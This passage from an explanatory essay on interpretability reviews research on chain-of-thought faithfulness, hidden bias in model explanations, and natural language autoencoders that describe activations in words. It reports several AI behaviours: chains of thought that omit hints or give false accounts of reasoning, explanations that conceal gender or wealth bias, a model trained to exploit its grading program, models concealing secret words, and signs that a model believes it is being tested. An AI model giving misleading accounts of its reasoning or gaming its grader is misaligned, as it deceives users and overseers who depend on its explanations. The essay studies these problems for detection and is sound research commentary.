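They solved this by letting different causal models explain different inputs. A combined model might read: "If the first number is 3 or less, the network adds the first two numbers first. If it is 4 to 6, the network adds the last two first. Otherwise, the network adds all three at once." (This is an illustration, not a finding about GPT-2.) A program assigned as many inputs as it could to models with intermediate steps while keeping accuracy above a chosen level, and left the rest to the trivial model. The researchers call the share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation the strength of the hypothesis.

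In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than their parts did when the required accuracy was 90 per cent or higher. The figures are clearer for a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (true and false)". When the researchers required perfect accuracy in layer 10, no single model covered more than half of the expressions, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another covered 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent, every model, single or combined, covered all 64 expressions, so that standard could not distinguish between the candidates. With only two possible answers, even a wrong account of the process will often predict the right answer.

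The higher coverage also makes the combined models look somewhat better than they are. The program chose each group of inputs by how well a model did on them, so some of the accuracy may come from selection. It also tested swaps only between inputs in the same group. If two models each covered a different 40 per cent of the inputs, they would together cover 80 per cent of the inputs, but only 32 per cent of the possible pairs would have both members in one group. A verbal explanation would also need a rule for which inputs belong in which group, because a reader couldn't apply a list of 48 expressions to a new one.

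### Leaving out a cause and naming a false one

An explanation can also fall short by omitting a cause. Suppose a fire started because someone dropped a match on dry grass. The explanation "the grass was dry" is incomplete but true, unlike "lightning struck", which is false. A reader could add the match to the incomplete explanation without taking anything back.

Most of the evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful comes from tests that look for omissions, such as the hint tests that Chen and colleagues ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A chain fails if the model switches to the hinted answer and the chain doesn't mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, using example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position, which reduced their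 accuracy by as much as 36 per cent, and never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought.

The hint test does not distinguish a chain of thought that only omits the hint from one that also says something false. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine came to 0.8 and derived 4 from it, but the researchers' tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8. Its chain of thought omitted the hint and also gave a false account of where the 0.8 came from. Another chain of thought might omit the hint but describe only steps that contributed to the answer.

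### Other tests of the same chains

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests conflate unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They studied three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-3-4b-it, on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, and on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts. One kind of hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, another put the answer in the prompt's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares, which also marked the correct options in the example questions.

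The hint test classified roughly 80 per cent or more of the chains as unfaithful in every combination of model, hint and question set. The rate was close to 100 per cent for the metadata and black-square hints. Two larger models did only somewhat better, and their lowest rate of unfaithfulness was about 65 per cent.

Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed. In the filler test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. In the unlearning test, they adjusted the model's weights to make it forget one step of the chain, then asked the question again without any chain of thought. They counted the chain as faithful if forgetting any one step changed the answer.

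The results varied widely. On ARC-Easy with black squares, 58 of Llama-3.2-3B's 95 failed chains passed the filler test. For every hint and question set, at least half of that model's chains that the unlearning test could handle passed it. But when gemma-3-4b-it answered StrategyQA questions with the professor's hint, none of its 83 failed chains passed either test. The larger Llama-3.3-70B had 471 failed chains on OpenbookQA with the metadata hint, and one passed the filler test.

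These results show that many chains that don't mention the hint still affect the answer, but not that the chains are accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a hint led the model to justify the hinted answer by reinterpreting an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be free of obstacles. If deleting an argument like that changes the answer, the filler test counts the chain as faithful, even though it misleads the reader about why the model chose the answer. Both tests measure whether the text affects the answer, while the hint test checks whether the text leaves something out, so it isn't surprising that their results differ from the hint test's.

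### Asking for more than one chain

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more opportunities. They generated 128 chains of thought for each question and kept those in which the model switched to the hinted answer. They then estimated the probability that at least one of k such chains would mention the hint, and called it faithful@k. If n chains switched and c of them mentioned the hint, then

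faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. The fraction is the probability of choosing only chains that are silent about the hint.

With the professor's hint, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, generating more chains made little difference for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the failure to mention the professor is incompleteness. They argue that if the model mentioned the hint only by chance, the three kinds of hint should have produced similar curves.

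Faithful@k does not support this conclusion, because it rises with k whenever the rate of mentions is above zero. In the ordinary hint test on ARC-Easy, gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the professor in about 17 per cent of cases and the metadata in about 0.4 per cent. If each chain mentioned them independently at these rates, at least one of 16 chains would mention the professor 95 per cent of the time and the metadata 7 per cent of the time. Different rates can therefore produce one steep curve and one nearly flat curve without any difference in kind.

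The experiment also doesn't confirm the paper's suggestion that models omit hints for lack of room, because generating more chains doesn't make any of them longer. Chatbot users also usually read one answer to a question rather than 16.

Another problem is that the researchers used a language model to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint, and it was often wrong. Compared with their own labels for 100 chains, it found only 31 per cent of the real mentions, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. It also reported a mention in about 11 per cent of the chains that had none. At that rate, 16 chains without a mention would produce at least one false report about 85 per cent of the time. The flat curves show that the judge can't have made mistakes this often for every kind of hint, but it's hard to know how much of the 0.9 consists of real mentions. The researchers checked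 that their filler and unlearning results hardly changed when they excluded every chain that contained words from the hint, but that check doesn't help with faithful@k.

### Influence that passes through a silent chain

Their last experiment is more convincing. It separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain of thought. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 10 per cent when it has the original question and chain. If adding the hint but keeping that chain raises the probability to 40 per cent, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If leaving out the hint but using the chain the model wrote after seeing it gives 35 per cent, the indirect effect is 25 points.

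Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects using only chains that did not mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, though it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. The larger Qwen3-32B was an exception, because the chains it wrote after seeing the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

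So the chains helped produce the decision. But a text can carry an influence while concealing it. A manager might hear from a friend that a job applicant is brilliant, read her application generously as a result, and hire her. If he writes that he hired her because of her impressive application, he is right that reading it led to his decision, but no one reading his note will learn that the friend influenced him.

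### When an omission misleads

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how serious an omission can be. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations usually cited the candidates' skills and personalities, often cited their ages, and never cited their gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

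Every skill that the model cited may have had some influence, in which case its explanations would contain nothing false about those skills. But an employer would conclude that gender made no difference. When people give reasons for a choice, they usually imply that these were the main ones, and in this case the implication is false. Adding "among other things" to the list of skills would avoid the falsehood but would still not help an employer worried about discrimination.

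Barez and colleagues respond to Zaman and Srivastava in a single sentence. They accept that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness, but write that "any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk". That may be true, but it doesn't address the objection. Zaman and Srivastava argue only that omitting a hint is not enough to prove a chain unfaithful, and they don't claim that all chains are faithful.

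Barez and colleagues could have given a better answer based on their own definition, which requires a faithful explanation to disclose all critical causes. A hint that changes the answer is a critical cause, so a chain of thought that omits it is unfaithful under this definition, even if everything in the chain is true. The disagreement is then partly about what "unfaithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava reserve the word for texts that misrepresent the reasoning, whereas Barez and colleagues also apply it to texts that leave out too much.

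Causal abstraction gives some support to each side. An explanation that leaves out the hint falsely implies, if read as a complete causal model, that changing the hint would not change the answer, but it implies nothing about the effect of such a change if read as a partial description of what happened. In practice, the judgment depends on which reading the text encourages, and a chain of thought that runs from the question to the answer without a gap encourages readers to treat it as complete.

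### One explanation with two scores

If explanations are graded by how much of the causal influence they mention, the grade depends on how one measures influence. Suppose an answer gets 10 units of support, 6 from pathway A and 4 from pathway B, and the explanation mentions only A. If influence is measured by contribution to that support, the explanation covers 60 per cent of the influence.

If a researcher removes A and a previously inactive backup supplies 5 units in its place, total support falls only from 10 to 9. Measured by this drop, the explanation covers 10 per cent of the support, although the network and the text are the same as before.

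The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two explanations. If B has no backup, removing it causes a 4-unit drop, so an explanation that mentions only B scores 40 per cent on both measures. It ranks below the explanation that mentions A if we count contributions, but above it if we count the effects of removal.

Both measures are valid, but they serve different purposes. Counting contributions shows what produced this answer. To change the answer, one needs to know what happens after a removal, and working on A would not help. A single percentage can't serve both purposes, but a good explanation could by mentioning A, B and the backup.

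### Whether explanations cite what mattered

Matton and colleagues measure how closely the influences cited in a model's explanations match what affects its answers. The influences they test are concepts in the question, such as a patient's symptoms or a candidate's age. For each concept, GPT-4o rewrites the question with that concept changed or removed and everything else the same. The concept's causal effect is the average change in the model's distribution of answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers also calculate how often the model's explanations cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between causal effect and citation rate across all the concepts in a question, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

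They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 responses to each version of every question. The table gives the average scores, each with a range that has a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
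| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, but the ranges overlap so much that the ranking could easily be wrong, and all three models are out of date. The individual questions are more informative than the ranking.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to decide who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and its explanations always cited what the men were doing. The men's actions had almost no effect on its answers (0.03), while their wealth, which it never cited, had a large effect (0.64). Its faithfulness score on this question was −0.34. When the researchers removed the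 information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model refuse to judge when a question mentions social groups, and that its explanations conceal this.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, because the men's behaviour did affect its answers. Yet its explanations almost never mentioned wealth either, and when the men's wealth was swapped, it became more than twice as likely to choose the one asking for help, who was now rich. Across all the questions, GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed the effect of safety training. Matton and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's omissions may be more harmful, even though its score is higher. In a medical example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never cited a patient's mental state on arrival, although this affected its answer more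 than any other concept in the question.

Correlation is also a lenient way to compare effects with mentions, because it ignores scale. If three concepts had effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and explanations mentioned them 1, 2 and 3 per cent of the time, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although almost every explanation would omit all three. The score also doesn't depend on how an explanation describes a concept's influence, so a model that favoured women could cite gender as a reason for preferring men without lowering its score.

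### Useful idealizations and deceptive ones

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that an explanation can give people understanding even if parts of it are false. He defends methods such as LIME, which explains one of a network's decisions by fitting a simple linear equation that approximates the network's outputs for similar inputs. If the network refused someone a loan, the equation might show that the applicant's debts counted most. Critics such as Rudin object that the equation is a rationalisation, because it doesn't work as the network does and sometimes gives different answers.

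Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that they prevent understanding, because the same is true of successful scientific models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract one another. Such molecules don't exist, and a more complicated equation gives more accurate results, but students who learn the simple law understand something about gases. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite, asexually reproducing population. No bat population is like that, but the assumptions make it easier to see why sharing is beneficial.

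Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealizations and names three signs that distinguish them from mistakes: they make a model simple enough to understand, they flag factors that make no difference, and they direct attention to one causal pattern among many. He regards these signs as evidence that can mislead. Barez and colleagues draw on his paper when they accept that a chain of thought can be faithful as an idealized causal model.

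Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science has never required strict truth, but looks for a way to separate good idealizations from deceptive ones. One case is a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The simplification did not last, because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The gas law also contains falsehoods and is still a good idealization, so containing falsehoods can't by itself be what was wrong with the nitrogen model.

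The difference seems to lie in what people wanted to know. Ignoring the attraction between molecules hardly changes the calculated pressure of an ordinary gas, and physicists know roughly when it starts to matter. The nitrogen model distorted the comparison between roads and farms that people would use it to make. An idealization is harmless if correcting it would not change the answer to the reader's question, and deceptive if correcting it would change the answer and the reader has no warning.

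By this standard, it is harmless to tell a curious user that one of Claude's addition routes estimates the sum, without mentioning that the features involved respond to ranges without sharp boundaries. GPT-3.5's explanations of its choice of nurse fail the standard. They show two of Fleisher's signs, simplicity and a focus on one pattern, but by omitting gender, they imply that it made no difference when it reversed the choice.

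The same explanation could be a fair idealization for one reader and deceptive for another. A programmer who wants to know whether the model read the applications at all might learn enough from the list of skills, but a rejected candidate would not. Fleisher sets a stricter condition for people in the candidate's position, because anyone who loses a loan, a job or their freedom is owed the real reason. A bank that tells an applicant his income was too low may leave out how the network weighed his income against everything else, but his income must have been what drove the decision.

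## Descriptions trained to carry an activation's content

A model's own account may leave out the reason that a bank must give an applicant, and the activations that might contain the reason are lists of thousands of numbers. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in words. They would normally train a model on correct answers, but nobody has a collection of activations with descriptions known to be true. A natural language autoencoder does not need one, because it uses a second model to turn each description back into numbers, which a program can compare with the original activation.

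### From numbers to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built these autoencoders for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two language models made from copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to read. The verbalizer takes in an activation and writes a few short passages of text. The reconstructor receives only that text and estimates the activation from it.

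A language model normally starts by converting each token of its prompt into a list of numbers. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, whose numbers are replaced with the activation. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that ends at the layer being read. It reads the description, and a formula learned in training converts its activation at the last token into the estimate of the original activation.

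A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model must be "thinking about" at each point. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. At this stage the verbalizer is learning to imitate guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 made from the text alone.

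The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. The error is the squared distance between the estimate and the original activation. Training adjusts the verbalizer to make descriptions that lead to small errors more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors. The error doesn't depend on whether the description is true, or even on whether a person could read it.

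The two models could therefore improve their score by developing a private code. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstructions got better. To discourage this, training also adds a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. When the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

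### How much of the activation comes back

The standard score for an autoencoder is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations had an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

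The missing 20 to 40 per cent could have several causes. A description may leave things out because it is limited to a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor may also fail to turn an accurate phrase into the right numbers. Or the activation may contain information that a language model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that may be unable to describe a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, even though other methods can detect the trigger. As with feature dictionaries, the size of the missing part is a poor measure of its importance.

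The part of an activation that is recovered may also be less informative than the score suggests. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that received only the last 12 tokens of the text the model had been reading instead of a description. It scored 0.64 on new documents. The autoencoder they compared it with scored about 0.8, and its descriptions contained runs of 11 tokens, on average, copied from the text. Quoting the text isn't false, since an activation partly records what the model has just read, but someone who already has the text learns nothing from the quotation about what the model did with it.

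Each autoencoder normally reads a single layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network, so its descriptions can cover only one stage of a computation that passes through every layer. Bazzani and Mossing tested theirs on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. For six of the words, the descriptions revealed the secret more reliably when the verbalizer received an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. Giving the verbalizer 28 layers at once also helped with these words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found differences between layers in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in the program that graded it. An autoencoder for a layer just before the midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned the grading program, whereas those for a later layer mentioned only particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

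### False claims that help

Many descriptions contain confabulations, which are invented details presented as fact. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the start of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, the description quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about wearing a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims about the source text to measure how often this happens. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat through training while the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general subject were right more often than names and quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims that also appeared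 in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

False claims may survive training because some of them help the reconstructor. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. This makes sense because the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still gives the reconstructor the right topic, Korean history. These were weak tendencies across many descriptions, so the test is a poor way to check any single claim.

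The two models also train together, so some false statements could remain useful for reconstruction. If the verbalizer always invented a silly heading for comic verse, the reconstructor could learn to recognize comic verse from that heading. Like any powerful model that maps between words and activations, the reconstructor can compensate for errors in the description.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training, in which a language-model judge compared each description with the text and rewarded accuracy. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The claims that would explain what the target model was doing are those about its inner state, but the judge could not check these against the text, so it was instructed neither to reward nor to penalize them.

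### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object to this standard in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A text can lead to an accurate reconstruction just by identifying the activation, much as a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him without knowing what he did. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that the text is faithful.

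Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that makes two claims about a state: that apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" activate it, and that the model is using it to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the apologetic words. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. They allow that the claim about bad news might affect the reconstruction. Even then, the score would depend on whether the words moved the estimate closer to the activation, and a false statement can do that as well as a true one, as the Korean chronicle did.

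Šekrst and Geld's other example uses the earlier prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppose one description of the Texas features is "the state where Dallas is", another is "the Lone Star State", and a simplified reconstructor recovers only Texas from each. Both descriptions get the same score. They hold that a reader can learn what the features contribute only from "the state where Dallas is", since the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

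This example is weaker than the argument it illustrates, because "the state where Dallas is" suggests how the model reached Texas but doesn't mention Austin or anything else the model does next. A clearer pair would be "Texas, which the model is using to find the capital" and "Texas, which the model represents but isn't using". These make opposite claims about whether the answer depends on Texas. The intervention that replaced Texas with California supports the first, but a reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally.

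A defender could reply that what a state is and what it does are not always separate. If an activation contains information about the word a model is about to write, a description that mentions the word will help to rebuild it. But "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" and "the model has been reminded of rabbits" might help equally, and only the first attributes a plan to the model. To decide between them, someone has to change the state and see what the model writes.

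### Editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet. Its first line ends with "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break between them, the autoencoder's description referred repeatedly to a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout and changed related words to match, such as "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, scaled the difference, and added it to the model's activation at the line break.

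When the change was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning consistently produced "mouse". The researchers suggest that in the newer model the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

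The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might only have made the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and altered the activation to match, odd answers became much more common. The edit did not mention any particular answer, and a random change to the activation had less effect. The behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt, though, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

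Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words had effects. They answer that "mouse" directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, which shows that the word picks out a state. The researchers learned what the state does by changing it and observing the model's output, not from the reconstruction score. A word that picked out the same region but described it wrongly would have scored just as well.

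They are right about the score, but in their answer they concede a good deal to the descriptions. If the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the plan should change the rhyme, and it often did. That claim passed the same kind of test as the label "Texas". Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend such edits as an easy way to test what a description claims about a state's role. But the evidence applies only to claims that someone has tested. The description that led to the mouse also contained the invented heading and the white jacket, and the edit still worked.

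It is less clear what to call the state in the number experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it to be the model's belief about what earns a reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain answers, could respond to the same edit in the same way. This may not matter much for a causal explanation. The experiment supports a useful explanation, "the model represented even numbers as rewarded, and this affected its answer", whether or not that representation is a belief.

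### Claims that are harder to check

Other methods can sometimes confirm a description. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and was relying on that answer instead of the tool's. When the researchers traced the model's features, they found that some features for numbers ending in 91 were active while it read the problem. These features influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

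No such check exists for the claims that interest safety researchers most, such as that a model secretly believes it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this belief in the descriptions for 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and for less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The signs appeared more often when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards those produced by a prompt saying it was being tested. They tended to appear less often when the researchers made test questions more realistic.

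Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would show the same pattern. In their favour, two of 50 transcripts of real programming work at Anthropic counted as showing awareness of a test, and both were conversations about designing tests. The model was presumably representing tests as a subject rather than its own situation as a test. Researchers could separate these possibilities with cases that fit one but not the others, such as a genuine request for help that looks like an exam question.

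Descriptions can also help an investigator even when they are not entirely faithful. In a contest to find the hidden motive of the model trained to exploit its grading program, an automated investigator with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. The researchers could recognise success because they had planted the motive, but they would not have this check for a motive that arose by accident.

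### When longer training makes descriptions worse

An autoencoder's descriptions can become less informative in some respects even as its reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tested descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations on several tasks, each of which required a judge to find something out from them. All the scores rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, reconstruction continued to improve but two of the scores fell.

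One of the two involved mathematics problems that the model had to answer without writing out any steps. A judge read the description of the activation just before the answer and decided whether it mentioned a plausible method, such as a particular formula. The other involved guessing whether a piece of prose came from the early, middle or late part of 1700 to 1920. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may help auditors more than it helps the reconstructor, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with details that help reconstruction more.

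A separate weakness of the mathematics test is that the judge assessed only whether the described method was plausible. A verbalizer that identified the type of problem could name a standard method for it without any information about which method the model used.

A test involving hints comes closer to testing faithfulness. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question wrongly, the researchers removed the misleading mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge tried to tell from the description of the final square whether the model had been misled. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and none of the researchers' changes to the autoencoder helped.

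Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a 2026 experiment by Karvonen, Ong and others in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. A causal explanation has to support that kind of prediction, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read causes directly from a description.

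The descriptions did reveal other information that was evidently present in the model's activations but that the model failed to use when asked. Qwen3-8B guessed an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, for nearly every wording of the question. The same was true of historical period and bloggers' ages.

### Which tokens to read

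A verbalizer writes more than a hundred tokens about each activation, so describing every position in a long conversation takes a lot of compute. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions from four open models to find out which positions are worth reading. In the conversations, either an attacker had planted hidden instructions or the model was lying or keeping a secret. A judge decided whether each description was about the threat.

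A simple program that used only a token's place in the conversation, such as in the user's message or just before the reply, usually chose better positions to read than measurements of the network's activity did. On three of the four sets of conversations, reading 5 per cent of positions turned up at least one relevant description almost as often as reading all of them. On the fourth, a collection of lies and honest answers, the rate was about 81 per cent of that from reading every position. The judge was given only the descriptions, so it could assess whether they were relevant but not whether they were true.

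The same experiment helps with text inversion, the worry that a verbalizer might work out the surrounding text from an activation and then draw its own conclusions from that text. Given an activation from the Dallas prompt, it could recover the word "Dallas" and add "Texas" from its own knowledge, even if the target model had memorised the whole phrase and never represented Texas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could make inferences that go beyond the activation.

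Torrielli and colleagues tested for text inversion with copies of each model, each trained to conceal one of three words ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave the copies the same prompts, none of which contained the words. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions contained the copy's own secret word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The verbalizer must have got the word from the activations, because identical text could not reveal which word a copy was concealing. This shows that a description can identify something hidden in an activation, but not that it correctly explains what the hidden word does there.

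*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested a verbalizer on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The researchers took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and gave the result to the verbalizer. Across many such analogies, the descriptions contained the expected fourth word 80 to 87 per cent of the time, and almost never contained the subtracted word. The verbalizer therefore responds systematically to directions in the activations, even for combinations absent from its training data.

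The researchers also subtracted an original model's activations from those of a further-trained copy to see what the training had changed. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt. Activations there can't depend on what the user asks, because a model reads from left to right, so any difference between the two models must come from the training.

### Asking questions of an activation

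An autoencoder's description may leave out what a reader wants to know. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) instead studies models that answer questions about an activation. In one demonstration, a language model had learned to play a game of getting the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. An activation oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word from the model's activations. Oracles trained on more varied tasks did better, including on tasks unlike those in their training.

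Researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know, usually from the text that produced the activation. This rewards correct answers more directly than reconstruction does, but only for facts that researchers can establish in advance. The question can also give the answer away. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian may guess yes, whereas no question prompts an autoencoder to use the word "Russian" in its description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to get past electronic locks, invented an irrelevant story about memorable brand names.

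Text inversion is a particular problem for oracles because many of the questions they are asked are about the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle could perform as well as an ideal one by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that, which makes the approach hard to evaluate. The paper improves the training conversations and gives the oracle activations from several layers and positions, but describes these changes as only a partial fix.

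Researchers could also train a model to describe its own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a model has privileged access to its own internal states and can therefore learn to explain them better than a method built from another model could. However, the verbalizers that found the secret words read the activations of retrained copies even though they were not retrained themselves, so a closely related model was good enough for that task at least. Privileged access would also not guarantee honest or accurate explanations, because what a model learns to write depends on what its training rewards.

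In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) show how far a text can diverge from the activations behind it. They trained small language models to write an explanation of a piece of code, followed by short tags stating facts about it, such as how its running time grows. During training, a simple classifier learned to predict the correct facts from the activations that accompanied the explanation, reaching 98.6 per cent accuracy. The written explanations were fluent but usually wrong. Given a program that sorts a list, one model correctly tagged the running time as growing with the square of the list's length, but its explanation described adding up a list in a single pass. The explanations gave the right running time about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three options.

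The activations may still have affected the model's output. In a simpler, artificial task, replacing the activations behind an explanation changed the model's final claim in 73 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained without the classifier. So the failure with code was a mismatch between activations and words, and Ananthula and Kumarappan don't claim to have shown that the explanations misrepresent the cause of the tags. They also partly caused the mismatch by deliberately training the models on explanations that didn't fit the code. Still, giving the classifier's task up to 10,000 times more weight in training didn't improve the explanations, because that task affects the activations without rewarding the model for choosing the right words.

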